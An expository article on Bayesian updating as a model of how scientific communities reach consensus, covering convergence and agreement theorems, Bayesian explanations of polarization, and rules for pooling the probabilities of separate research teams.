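# Bayesian Updating as a Model of Scientific Consensus

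## What it means to say that science updates like a Bayesian

Bayesian updating, named after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, is a rule for changing how strongly one believes a hypothesis when new evidence comes in. A person starts with some probability that the hypothesis is true, compares how well it and its rivals predicted the new evidence, and raises or lowers the probability accordingly. Statisticians use the rule to analyze data. Many scientists and philosophers also propose it as a model of science itself, in which researchers begin with different degrees of belief, share their evidence and gradually come to agree.

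Working scientists tend to describe the idea informally. In *What Makes A Discovery?*, the astrophysicist Dan Hooper (2023) wrote that "we are all Bayesians – at least informally", meaning that people are more skeptical of information that surprises them. His best example is a pair of announcements from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. In 2012 its two main experiments reported a new particle at about 5 standard deviations, the usual threshold for a discovery in particle physics. Physicists had fully expected the Higgs boson, and they began almost at once to call the new particle by that name. In 2016 the same experiments reported an excess of photon pairs that nobody had expected, at about 4.6 standard deviations by Hooper's rough estimate. Some 500 papers followed, but even the keenest supporters put the chance of a new particle at about 50%, and the excess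 disappeared with more data.

In *Contribution by M. A. Girolami* (2014), a statistician's comment on a set of Bayesian case studies, Girolami describes an "almost wholesale adoption" of the Bayesian framework by astronomers and cosmologists, who he says regard it as a "formal codification of the scientific method". Cell biologists he worked with had thought of statistics as a source of the p-values that journals demanded, but they took to the Bayesian approach once they saw it. But Girolami is describing how scientists analyze data. An astronomer can analyze her telescope images with a Bayesian program and still change her mind about dark matter for reasons that never went into the program.

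### The rule, and two researchers who use it

The arithmetic is easiest with odds. The odds on a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its rival, so with only two hypotheses in play a probability of 0.5 makes odds of 1, and a probability of 0.01 makes odds of 1 to 99. Bayes' theorem then reads:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{Bayes factor}$$

The prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. The likelihood is how probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true. The Bayes factor is the likelihood under one hypothesis divided by the likelihood under another. A Bayes factor of 3 means the evidence was three times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second.

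A skeptical researcher might give a hypothesis a prior probability of 0.01, and an agnostic one might give it 0.5. Separate teams then publish one result after another, each with a Bayes factor of 3 in favor of the hypothesis.

| Results so far | Skeptic | Agnostic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.996 | 0.29 |
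| 10 | 0.998 | 0.99998 | 0.002 |

After ten results, the agnostic's and the skeptic's probabilities are both above 0.99, so for practical purposes they agree. They converge less smoothly than the slogan suggests. The gap between their probabilities grows before it shrinks, and a poll after the second result would have shown them further apart than at the start. The agnostic's odds remain 99 times the skeptic's throughout, but both sets of odds eventually become so large that this ratio makes little difference to the probabilities.

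The example also assumes that the results are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one result doesn't help predict another. Otherwise, we couldn't simply multiply the 3s together. It also assumes that both researchers assign each result a likelihood ratio of 3. If the skeptic thinks the experiments are sloppy and assigns each a ratio of 1.5, ten results raise her probability to only 0.37. Mathematicians have worked out the conditions under which shared evidence must make people's beliefs converge, and agreement about the likelihoods is an important one.

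### What people might be claiming

The claim that science is Bayesian can be descriptive, meaning that scientific communities change their opinions roughly in line with Bayes' theorem. In *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Strevens (2012) divides this claim into three parts for a single scientist: she has numerical degrees of belief in the competing hypotheses, those numbers obey the laws of probability, and she revises them by Bayes' rule. The first part is questionable, and Strevens grants that one can reasonably doubt whether anyone has a precise number for every theory in her field. The traditional reply, from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, is that bets reveal the numbers. For example, a person who will bet on rain at even odds, but at no worse odds, has a degree of belief of 0.5 that it will rain. In *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, Glymour (1980) accepted that this works for some propositions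 but pointed out that people may dislike risk or doubt that the bet will ever pay. The second worry seems serious for a bet on the nature of dark matter.

The as-if reading requires only that opinions change as though people had updated by Bayes' rule, however they actually reasoned. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) reviews a result of this kind that economists have for individuals. A person is dynamically consistent, roughly, if she still wants to do what she had planned to do on hearing the news once it arrives. An economist can represent such a person as a Bayesian with her own, possibly mistaken, view of how the news comes about.

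A scientific community can update like a Bayesian even if none of its members changes their mind. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) showed that Bayesian updating has the same form as the replicator equation, a basic model of natural selection. In that equation, each type's share of a population grows in proportion to its fitness, and in Bayes' theorem, each hypothesis's probability grows in proportion to its likelihood. Suppose 20 labs are committed to one theory and 80 to its rival, and no lab ever switches. The first theory gave the latest result three times the probability that its rival did, and as a result each of its labs trains three successors while each rival lab trains one. In the next generation, the theory has 60 labs against 80, or 43 percent of the total, which is also the probability that a Bayesian with a prior of 0.2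 would give the theory after a Bayes factor of 3.

*Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) notes that the match holds only for selection without mutation in an infinite population, and that many systems follow the same equation without inferring anything. In science, the counterpart of a mutation would presumably be a student who leaves the lab with a different theory from her supervisor's, which is fairly common. For the match to hold, the number of students a lab trains would also have to depend on how well its theory predicts, rather than on something like the lab's success in raising money.

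The normative claim is that scientists ought to change their opinions by Bayes' theorem. Hooper makes both this claim and the descriptive one. He calls the physicists' different reactions to the two announcements rational, complains about colleagues whose opinions don't change whatever the data, and wants scientists to state their priors publicly to remedy this. The best-known argument for the normative claim is the Dutch book: a person who bets according to degrees of belief that break the laws of probability will accept some combination of bets that loses money whatever happens. Glymour replied that such a person could turn some of the bets down. Either way, evidence about how scientists behave has little bearing on the normative claim, because scientists may fail to reason as they should.

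All of these claims change when the subject shifts from a person to a community, because a community has no probability of its own until someone picks a pooling rule, a way of turning several people's probabilities into one. If the rule is a plain average, the skeptic and the agnostic start at 0.255. A single Bayesian who started there would move to 0.51 after one result with a Bayes factor of 3, but the pair's average moves only to 0.39, even though both of them updated correctly. An observer who tracked only average opinion might therefore conclude that a field was updating too slowly when every member was following Bayes' theorem. Averaging the logarithms of their odds would avoid this mismatch.

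### What counts as a consensus

Consensus here means wide, but not necessarily complete, agreement among the relevant experts. In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Dellsén uses climate change to show how consensus differs from unanimity. In a well-known survey of the literature, 97.1 percent of the abstracts that took a position endorsed the view that human activity is partly responsible for recent warming. He counts another 1.9 percent as rejecting it and 1.0 percent as explicitly uncertain.

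Figures like these count people or papers that accept a theory, while Bayes' theorem uses degrees of belief, so someone has to choose how strong a belief counts as acceptance. After five results, the two researchers above disagree if the threshold is 0.95 but have a consensus if it is 0.7. Dellsén works with acceptance and rejection partly because scientists mostly speak to the public in those terms.

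Experts can also agree that they don't know. The statistician Jay Kadane and his colleagues asked whether North Atlantic hurricanes had become more frequent over 150 years. Early records came from ships and landfalls, and later ones from satellites that miss nothing, so the team had to model how likely observers were to notice a storm in each period. They found that changes that seemed harmless to the prior on one parameter could make the trend rising, flat or falling. Kadane took this as a case where pressure for consensus does harm. Gelman (2026), in *A consensus–but it's a consensus of uncertainty*, answered that the proper consensus was that nobody knows. Kadane was not satisfied, because saying this can hide real differences of opinion, and he has a point. A field split evenly between probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 has no consensus, even though its average is the same as that of a field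 in which everyone says 0.5.

Scientists can also come to agree without much evidence. Dellsén gives the example of N-rays, which the eminent French physicist René Blondlot announced in the early twentieth century. Although N-rays do not exist, several other French physicists then reported seeing them too, and the theory became widely accepted in France, presumably because of Blondlot's standing. Before crediting a consensus to Bayesian updating, one has to rule out this sort of conformity.

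### Could the descriptive claim turn out false?

If chance alone would produce the photon excess 5 times in a million, and a new particle would produce it for certain, the Bayes factor is about 200,000, and a physicist who ended at even odds must have started at about 1 to 200,000. But Hooper points out that the collider's teams had run many thousands of searches, which on his illustrative figure raises the chance of a fluke to about 5 percent. The Bayes factor is then about 20, and the physicist must have started at about 1 to 20. Both accounts fit her reaction, and so would many others. Hooper says that many of his colleagues are reluctant to put numbers on their priors, so there is little to check these accounts against.

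Glymour wrote that one can nearly always bring a particular inference into line with Bayes by assigning suitable degrees of belief, "but we learn nothing from this agreement". Psychologists later had the same dispute over Bayesian models of the mind. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, Bowers and Davis argued that these models are unfalsifiable because modelers can alter the priors and likelihoods until the model fits. In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied that the critics had misdescribed how researchers use the models and had not tested the models against specific alternatives.

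In *Tests of Bayesian Rationality* (2021), the economist Pooya Molavi proves that almost any change in belief is consistent with Bayesian updating if an observer sees only people's beliefs before and after they learn something, and not what they learned or expected to learn. Essentially the only change the observer can rule out is a hypothesis rising from zero probability. In Molavi's example, a person starts at 0.5 and always becomes more confident, moving to 0.8 a quarter of the time and to 1 otherwise. A Bayesian should not expect her own belief to rise on average, but this person could still be updating correctly if she thought there was a 44 percent chance of a third kind of signal, one that would have sent her belief to zero, and that signal never comes. Her only mistake would be about how the evidence is produced. A reader of scientific journals could make a similar mistake by expecting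 negative results in a field whose journals don't print them.

The claim becomes testable when we know what the evidence is. Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, found that "anything goes" if subjects may believe whatever they like about the experiment, so even overconfidence and stubbornness are consistent with Bayesian updating. Once the design restricts what they can believe about it, Bayesian updating makes predictions that can fail. Observing several people at once also makes the claim easier to test. Deb and Renou (2021), in *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning*, considered people who share a prior and see the same evidence but differ in how much proof they demand. If one employer interviews candidate A and rejects B, while another with the same files rejects A and interviews B, no shared set of beliefs can explain both decisions. This test no longer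 works if each employer may have private information.

Another test needs no record of the evidence. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, start from the idea that a person who keeps changing her mind ought to be learning something. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in her probability *p*, and uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*). For a Bayesian, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Someone who swings from 0.3 to 0.7 and back ten times has 3.2 units of movement but is exactly as uncertain as when she began. Among more than three thousand forecasters of geopolitical events, movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 20 percent on average. In a large sports betting market, Augenblick and Rabin found that the two nearly matched after they removed rapid price changes that looked like trading noise.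 So a group's price can look Bayesian where individuals do not, although the forecasters and bettors were different people answering different questions.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) uses the same equality to look for a more specific error, inferring too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence. As Molavi notes, tests of this kind assume that people are right about how the evidence arises, so a failure doesn't rule out Bayesian updating. People who fail may be updating badly, or they may be updating well on a false picture of the world.

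The descriptive claim that a scientific community updates like a Bayesian can be tested only if someone specifies the priors and likelihoods in advance. Several findings would then count against it. Opinions might move in the wrong direction, or much too far. They might depend on the order in which conditionally independent results appeared, whereas a Bayesian multiplies the likelihoods and gets the same answer in any order. Or they might shift when a famous colleague states a view without offering new evidence.

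Few sources of evidence meet that standard. A theorem can establish the conditions under which people who update correctly on shared evidence will agree, but not whether any actual physicist updates. Simulations add communication between researchers but still assume that they update. A historian can show that scientists reacted sensibly given plausible priors, but she chooses those priors already knowing the outcome. Experiments on researchers come closest to a fair test because the experimenter can write down the prior and control the evidence, though the question is usually artificial. Citations and published claims track the movement of a whole field, so they bear on the as-if reading but reveal very little about how individual scientists reason. Where a field combines its evidence by explicit Bayesian calculation, anyone can check the updating, but one still has to ask the people in the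 field whether they believe the result.

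## When shared evidence brings people with different priors to agree

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that, under one condition, two people who watch the same endless stream of data can expect their opinions to merge, even if they start with very different probabilities for how the stream will go. Bayesians have since used results like this to answer the charge that a science built on personal priors would be merely subjective.

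Call the two people's probabilities P and Q. The distance between them is the size of their biggest disagreement about any event A:

$$d(P,Q)=\sup_{A}\,|P(A)-Q(A)|$$

The distance is 0 if they agree about everything, and 1 if one of them is sure of something that the other has ruled out. The theorem's condition is absolute continuity. P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q if every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. When this holds in both directions, neither person gives probability zero to anything the other thinks possible, though they can still disagree greatly about how probable things are.

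In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart state the theorem for two people with priors P and Q who keep learning the same evidence, which would eventually settle every question on which they have an opinion. If P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, then P gives probability 1 to the distance between their posteriors shrinking to zero. If Q is also absolutely continuous with respect to P, then Q gives this probability 1 too.

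In QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture with code, a skeptic who expects about 11 percent heads and an optimist who expects about 89 percent watch the same coin. The proof tracks the probability that the optimist had given to the whole sequence of flips so far, divided by the probability that the skeptic had given to it. If the coin really lands heads 65 percent of the time, this ratio settles near 76. Once it has settled, both must give about the same probability to the next stretch of flips, so they now make the same forecasts. The optimist's better record on the early flips remains in the ratio but doesn't affect these forecasts.

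### What the theorem leaves open

*Change My View?* (2026), a study of persuasion in online debates, summarizes the result by saying that the forecasts of Bayesians with non-dogmatic priors will "inevitably converge". That is a bit stronger than what Blackwell and Dubins proved. They showed that each person is certain, according to their own probabilities, that the forecasts will merge, but that person could be wrong. Glymour made the same complaint about a related theorem on convergence to the truth, which shows only that Bayesians are certain they will find the truth.

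In the coin example, both people spread their probability smoothly over all possible rates of heads, so each gives probability zero to a rate of exactly 0.65. As QuantEcon points out, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem therefore doesn't cover a coin with that rate. The two people's opinions about that coin still merge, but proving this requires a different theorem.

The theorem also concerns only the limit, so it puts no limit on how long agreement can take. QuantEcon simulated 80 coins, with rates of heads drawn from the skeptic's prior. The average distance between the two people's beliefs was still 0.49 after 500 flips and 0.30 after 2,000. Agreement was slowest for coins that landed heads less than 0.4 percent of the time, a range to which the optimist had given almost no probability. The distance doesn't always fall steadily, either. In one small example, the first observation raises its expected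 value from 0.20 to 0.23.

These numbers make the disagreement look worse than it is, because the distance measures the largest disagreement about any event in the infinite future. The two people's forecasts of the next flip differ by 7/(*n* + 9) after *n* flips, which is 78 percentage points at the start and 1.4 after 500 flips. Whether they agree therefore depends on the question, and a scientist who only wants to predict the next measurement can stop arguing long before one who wants to know the exact rate.

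Leonard Savage had already proved a simple version of the theorem in 1954, for people who consider a list of possible rates for a coin and all give some probability to the true one. If the true rate is 0.6 and a rival theory puts it at 0.5, then 300 heads in 500 flips give a Bayes factor of about 24,000 in favor of the true rate, enough to outweigh most differences in priors. In 1982 the logicians Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a counterpart for hypotheses stated in a formal language, which is closer to what philosophers mean by a scientific theory. Shaffer (2008) points out in *Bayesianism, Convergence and Social Epistemology* that these proofs all require people to agree from the start on which hypotheses get probability zero.

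### Agreement from opinions alone

Blackwell and Dubins considered two people with different priors and the same evidence. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, the game theorist Robert Aumann (1976) instead considered two people who have the same prior but may have seen different evidence. He proved that if their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge is a strong requirement because both people must know the posteriors, each must know that the other knows them, each must know that the other knows that, and so on without end.

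Suppose two labs share a prior of 0.5 for a hypothesis, and each privately runs one experiment. The first gets a result with a Bayes factor of 3 in favor and moves to 0.75. The second gets a result with a Bayes factor of 3 against and moves to 0.25. They then announce their posteriors but not their data. Each lab can work out the other's Bayes factor from its posterior, so once both understand the announcement, they return to 0.5 and no longer disagree.

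Nobody has full common knowledge, but assuming that people do is a fairly harmless idealization. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) extends earlier results showing that large disagreements remain impossible when people have only approximate common knowledge.

Aumann's theorem assumes a common prior, so it can't explain how scientists with different starting points come to agree. The skeptic at 0.01 and the agnostic at 0.5 from the earlier example can know each other's opinions fully and still disagree, because neither has any evidence that the other lacks. The theorem does suggest that scientists with similar starting points should take each other's conclusions seriously as evidence.

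### How the same evidence can push people apart

In the earlier example the gap between the skeptic and the agnostic widened at first, but both were moving up. Nielsen and Stewart's main definition of polarization is stricter: the person with the lower probability goes down and the person with the higher one goes up. They show that evidence E does this to two people's opinions about A exactly when the Bayes factors they assign to it lie on opposite sides of 1:

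$$\frac{P_1(E\mid A)}{P_1(E\mid \text{not }A)}<1<\frac{P_2(E\mid A)}{P_2(E\mid \text{not }A)}$$

Shared evidence moves two people's beliefs in opposite directions only if they disagree about which side it favors. They can disagree about this without being stupid or stubborn. In one example, two polling experts hear which candidates have won the primaries of two parties. One expert thinks the first party has nominated its weaker candidate, and lowers her estimate of the party's chances from 5/12 to 1/3. The other thinks it has nominated the strongest candidate in the race, and raises his estimate from 7/12 to 2/3.

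Their coin example is more extreme, since two people who agree about a claim come to disagree about it after seeing the same evidence. One gives some claim G a probability of 0.1 and the other gives it 0.9. Both think that a coin is fair and has nothing to do with G. Let A be the claim that either the coin lands heads and G is true, or it lands tails and G is false. Both people give A a probability of 0.5. Then the coin lands heads. A is now true exactly when G is, so the first person's probability for A drops to 0.1 and the second's rises to 0.9. If the coin had landed tails, the first person's would have risen to 0.9 and the second's would have dropped to 0.1.

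Shared evidence can also make people disagree about a claim they had agreed on, and this could easily happen in a laboratory. Two physicists might agree on how likely it is that a particle is present but disagree about whether their detector was wired the right way round. If the detector reads "yes", the physicist who trusts the wiring becomes more confident that the particle is there, while the one who thinks the wiring is reversed becomes less confident. Their old disagreement about the wiring has led them to disagree about the particle, which is the question everyone cares about.

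One might hope that unlimited evidence would cure this. Nielsen and Stewart show what happens if absolute continuity fails only slightly, so that the two people still agree about which finite stretches of data are possible. One can always split P into a part that is absolutely continuous with respect to Q and a part that lives entirely on things Q has ruled out. If the first part has weight δ, then under shared, accumulating and complete evidence

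$$P(\text{the distance goes to }0)=\delta,\qquad P(\text{the distance goes to }1)=1-\delta$$

They call this the Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law. P can't give any probability to ending up somewhere in between.

Suppose two physicists are measuring how often a particle decays to the left. One thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a symmetry of nature makes the rate exactly one half, and she spreads the other 90 percent smoothly over all rates. Her colleague spreads all his probability smoothly, which gives zero to every exact value. She should give probability 0.9 to their eventually agreeing fully and 0.1 to their polarizing completely. He is certain that they will agree, because she hasn't ruled out anything to which he gives positive probability. If the symmetry is real, she will become almost sure of it while he gives it zero forever, even though their forecasts of the next decay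 will become arbitrarily close. Whether this is a serious disagreement depends on whether they care about the symmetry or only about the forecasts.

### Two researchers and one instrument

Absolute continuity also isn't enough if the data can't settle the question that matters. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, consider people who are slightly unsure how their evidence comes about. In a small version of their example, two researchers, Ana and Ben, want to know whether a lake contains a certain compound. Ana's prior probability that it does is 1/3, and Ben's is 2/3. They test the water repeatedly with one instrument, which reads either positive or negative.

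Ana is 99 percent sure that the instrument is right between 79 and 81 percent of the time, while Ben is 99 percent sure that it is right between 74 and 76 percent of the time. Each assigns the remaining 1 percent to the possibility that the instrument is faulty, in which case all rates of positive readings are equally likely, whatever is in the lake.

After a very large number of tests, 80 percent of the readings have been positive. Ana had packed 99 percent of her probability into a band two points wide, so this rate has a probability density of 49.51 for her if the compound is present. If the compound is absent it has a density of only 0.01. Her Bayes factor is 4,951, and she goes from 0.33 to 0.9996. For Ben, a rate of 80 percent is outside the expected band whether or not the compound is there. Its density is 0.01 either way, his Bayes factor is 1, and he concludes that the instrument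 is broken and stays at 0.67. Other long-run rates are no better for agreement:

| Positive readings in the long run | Ana | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.9996 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 75% | 0.33 | 0.9999 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.0004 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.0001 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins, because Ana and Ben agree perfectly about the readings. In the first row, for example, both expect 80 percent of future tests to come out positive. They still disagree about what is in the lake. Before the first test, each is about 99 percent sure of learning the answer and about 99 percent sure that the other won't.

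Reducing the 1 percent doesn't help. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this fragility affects every model in which people know exactly how their evidence arises. Adding a vanishingly small amount of a suitable kind of doubt can always leave both people almost certain that they will disagree substantially and permanently.

How much this should worry anyone depends on whether scientists would react as Ben does, and his reaction is rather strange. He expected 75 percent, got 80, and rejected the instrument. Acemoglu and colleagues defend the general idea that a surprising result can cast doubt on its source with the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear program. Radioactive residue at three sites would be clear evidence of a program, but residue at every site in the country would make people suspect the detector. That seems right for huge surprises. When the surprise is only five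 percentage points, most scientists would take the result as evidence for the compound, because 80 is much closer to 75 than to the 25 percent they would expect from clean water.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that, given some regularity conditions, the outcome depends on how fast the probability a person gives to a rate falls as that rate gets further from the one she expected. If it falls as quickly as the tails of a normal distribution, people still come to agree. If it falls more slowly, as some power of the distance, some disagreement always remains, but it may be tiny. Suppose Ben's probability falls inversely with the square of the distance. A rate of 80 percent is 5 points from what he expects if the compound is present and 55 points from what he expects if it is absent. His Bayes factor is then 11 squared, or 121, which raises his probability that the compound is present to 0.996,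 too close to Ana's for anyone in the lab to notice the difference. But if he had expected the instrument to be right 60 percent of the time and 90 percent of the readings came out positive, his Bayes factor would be only 2.8 and his probability would end at 0.85. The remaining disagreement is serious when researchers disagree a lot about how good the instrument is, which does happen.

Agreement can also be temporary, so an early consensus in a field may not last. A few dozen readings aren't enough to distinguish an instrument that is right 80 percent of the time from one that is right 75 percent of the time, so at first Ana and Ben interpret the readings in much the same way. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this period of near-agreement can be arbitrarily long if the initial doubt is small enough. In one of their calculations, with priors of 2/3 and 1/3 and a doubt of about one in a thousand,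 the expected disagreement falls at first, begins to grow rapidly after about 30 observations, and eventually approaches 5/9.

Suen (2025), in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, studies a simpler kind of doubt. Each public signal is the sum of the true value, a constant bias and random noise. Averaging removes the noise, so everyone eventually learns the sum of the truth and the bias, but no amount of data separates the two. A person who began by expecting a true value *s*₀ and a bias *b*₀ ends up with the estimate

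$$\hat{s}=s_0+\varphi\,(s+b-s_0-b_0)$$

where *s* and *b* are the actual value and bias, and φ is the share of the surprise that she puts down to the true value.

Suppose the lake contains 10 units of the compound and the instrument has no bias. Ana expected 6 units and Ben expected 12. Both correctly guess that the bias is zero, but each is as unsure about the bias as about the lake and treats the two as independent, so φ is one half. Ana's estimate ends at 8 and Ben's at 11, and more readings won't change either. Their uncertainty about the bias keeps them 3 units apart even though the instrument is unbiased.

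Suen also shows how the gap can grow. A person may suspect that a company testing its own vaccine exaggerates most when the truth is least impressive. If her suspicion is strong enough, she will lower her opinion of the vaccine when the company reports a better result than she expected. Her φ is then negative, and if her colleague trusts the company, the same report drives them apart. Computer simulations of scientists who distrust one another's data have also produced splits.

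Ana and Ben can solve this problem by running the instrument on a sample that they know contains exactly 10 units. This shows them the instrument's bias directly, and they can then use the old readings to settle their argument about the lake. More of the same data would never have settled it. In that sense, the theorems about shared evidence are a good argument for calibration.

### Polarization that people can see coming

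Shared evidence can polarize people even when neither doubts its source. Danenberg (2026), in *Bayesian Polarization*, gives an example with two political questions, economic policy and immigration policy, each with a liberal and a conservative answer. On each question, one person gives the liberal answer a probability of 5/8 and the other gives it 3/8. They then learn that the right answers are either both liberal or both conservative, but not which. The first person had thought two liberal answers three times as probable as two conservative ones, so ruling out the mixed cases moves her to 3/4 on each question. The second had thought the reverse and moves to 1/4. Both updated correctly, but they are now further apart on both questions.

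In the long run, two Bayesians in this setting can diverge on every question taken separately, but Danenberg proves that they can't also diverge, in the same consistent direction, on combinations of answers. Bayesian updating allows the kind of polarization that survey researchers mostly track, which is on one issue at a time. Lasting divergence on combinations of answers would be much harder to explain by Bayesian updating.

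The philosopher Kevin Dorst has a more general objection to these explanations. The rule behind Molavi's example is that a Bayesian should not expect her own belief to rise on average, but real polarization is often predictable. In Dorst's example, a politically unopinionated man is at 50 percent on whether abortion is wrong and at 50 percent on whether guns increase safety. He sees no link between the two questions, so he also gives 50 percent to the claim that they have the same answer. But he knows that he is about to become opinionated and that most opinionated people accept both claims or reject both. Either way, he will think it likely that the two questions have the same answer. If he sees an 80 percent chance of ending up at 70 percent or higher on that claim, he should expect to be at 56 percent or more on average. A standard Bayesian who expected this would already be at 56 percent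 or more.

Dorst's more general proof assumes that the man expects his future opinions on the two questions to be correlated, and that he doesn't expect to see less of a connection between the questions than he sees now. The second assumption can fail if he already sees a connection, because becoming sure of both answers will shrink the measured connection (the covariance) towards zero. Someone who is sure of both answers has nothing to learn about one from the other. So the objection is strongest against a person who starts out thinking the questions unrelated.

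Still, it identifies predictable shifts in belief, which the examples in this section can't explain. The physicists with the badly wired detector don't know which way the reading will move their beliefs, and neither Ana nor Ben can expect to move in a particular direction. But a graduate student choosing between two rival labs can often guess which theory she would believe in five years at each lab, and the two guesses differ. If she is right, she isn't a standard Bayesian. Dorst thinks predictable shifts can be reasonable for someone who is unsure what the rational opinion is, but this departs from the standard model, and the convergence theorems don't apply to it.

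### How much of this applies to a real field

Shaffer argues that the theorems hardly ever apply, because scientists disagree about which hypotheses are possible. Some evolutionary biologists think selection acts only on genes, others that it acts only on individuals, and others that it can also act on groups. Physicists share the equations of quantum mechanics but dispute whether the theory needs an extra rule for the collapse of the wave function. Shaffer concludes that Bayesians must either restrict the theorems to tiny groups whose members have exactly the same list of possible hypotheses, or admit that nobody has objectively confirmed quantum mechanics or Darwinian evolution in the Bayesian sense.

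His examples don't quite show this. A biologist who believes that selection acts on genes may still give group selection a probability of 0.02, which is enough for the theorem. Nielsen and Stewart point out that probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 are compatible with absolute continuity, while probabilities of zero and one in a million are not. The problem arises only when someone gives a theory zero probability, and people who argue loudly against a theory have not necessarily done so. Even a zero doesn't always prevent agreement. By the consensus-or-polarization law, a scientist who gives a total probability of 0.05 to possibilities her colleague has ruled out can still expect agreement with probability 0.95, provided the evidence is as complete as the law requires.

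Shaffer argues more convincingly against the proposal that everyone should give some probability to every logically possible hypothesis. Nobody could do this, since scientists have never formulated most of those hypotheses. And a community that has ruled out the truth from the start, or never thought of it, can converge on something false. Shaffer accepts that the strength of his case depends on how often scientists disagree about what is possible, which is a question for sociologists. Nielsen and Stewart likewise write that the claim that scientific communities satisfy absolute continuity "needs empirical support". Defining a scientific community as a group of people who have ruled out the same things wouldn't provide that support, because it would make the claim true by definition.

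The theorems are most useful as a guide to where agreement should be easy. It should come quickly when researchers consider the same hypotheses, agree about what each one predicts, and can check their instruments against a known standard. It should come more slowly, or not at all, when they dispute whether to trust the data. Researchers should also agree about what they will observe sooner than about why. In quantum mechanics, for example, physicists with very different interpretations make the same predictions for nearly every experiment they can carry out. The results therefore have Bayes factors close to 1 between the interpretations, and a century of excellent data has done little to resolve the disagreement.

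## Combining the findings of separate teams

Most theorems about shared evidence assume that everyone sees all of it. In practice, each team sees its own data and learns about other teams' work from a paper, an abstract or a remark at a conference. It often learns what the others concluded but not how strong their evidence was.

Suppose two teams share a prior of 0.2 for a hypothesis, run separate experiments, and both end up at 0.5. Each team's odds have risen from 1:4 to 1:1, so each must have found evidence with a Bayes factor of 4. If the two results are conditionally independent, the factors multiply to 16, which raises the odds from 1:4 to 4:1. The field as a whole should therefore put the probability at 0.8 rather than 0.5, and each team should become much more confident when it learns that the other agrees.

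If both teams had analyzed the same data, there would be only one Bayes factor of 4, so 0.5 would be right and 0.8 would double-count the data. The teams' opinions are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from the opinions alone which answer is correct. Teams should therefore combine their evidence and not their conclusions. Other people can multiply their own prior odds by a Bayes factor, but if they are given only a posterior, they have to guess what prior it started from and where the data came from.

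The same reasoning works for any number of teams. Campbell and How (2014), in *Approximate Decentralized Bayesian Inference*, wanted networks of computers to learn from scattered data without a central hub. For *N* learners with a common prior and conditionally independent data, the rule is

$$\text{combined posterior}\;\propto\;\text{prior}^{\,1-N}\times\prod_{i=1}^{N}\text{posterior}_i$$

Each posterior contains the prior, so multiplying the posteriors counts the prior *N* times, and the first term removes the extra copies. In one of their examples, ten learners each get ten measurements of an unknown quantity. The measurements have a variance of 1 and the prior has a variance of 2. Precision is one divided by the variance, so each learner ends with a precision of 10.5, of which 0.5 comes from the prior. Adding these up gives 105, and removing the nine surplus priors leaves 100.5, the same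 precision a single analyst would reach with all 100 measurements.

People can easily forget to take out the extra priors. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, imagine three friends in Southern California planning a day at the beach. None of them has seen a forecast, but it is sunny there 80 percent of the time, so each gives sunshine a probability of 0.8. If they multiplied their odds, they would get a probability of 0.985, because they would have counted the local climate three times.

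### Three ways to pool opinions

Sometimes the opinions are all anyone has. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, review three rules for turning them into one. Write $P_i(h)$ for person *i*'s probability for hypothesis *h*, $w_i$ for the weight that person gets, and *c* for whatever constant makes the group's probabilities add up to 1:

$$\text{linear:}\quad P(h)=\sum_i w_i\,P_i(h)$$

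$$\text{geometric:}\quad P(h)=c\prod_i P_i(h)^{w_i}$$

$$\text{multiplicative:}\quad P(h)=c\,P_0(h)\prod_i P_i(h)$$

In the linear and geometric rules, the weights add up to 1. In the multiplicative rule, $P_0$ corrects for what everyone believed beforehand. If *n* people share a prior *p*, then $P_0$ is proportional to $1/p^{\,n-1}$, which gives Campbell and How's formula. If the shared prior treats all the hypotheses as equally likely, the correction has no effect. Easwaran and colleagues call this simplest version Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others".

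With two people, equal weights and two hypotheses, the rules give these answers:

| Opinions | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative, shared prior 0.5 | Multiplicative, shared prior 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 0.97 and 0.96 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.999 | 0.9997 |

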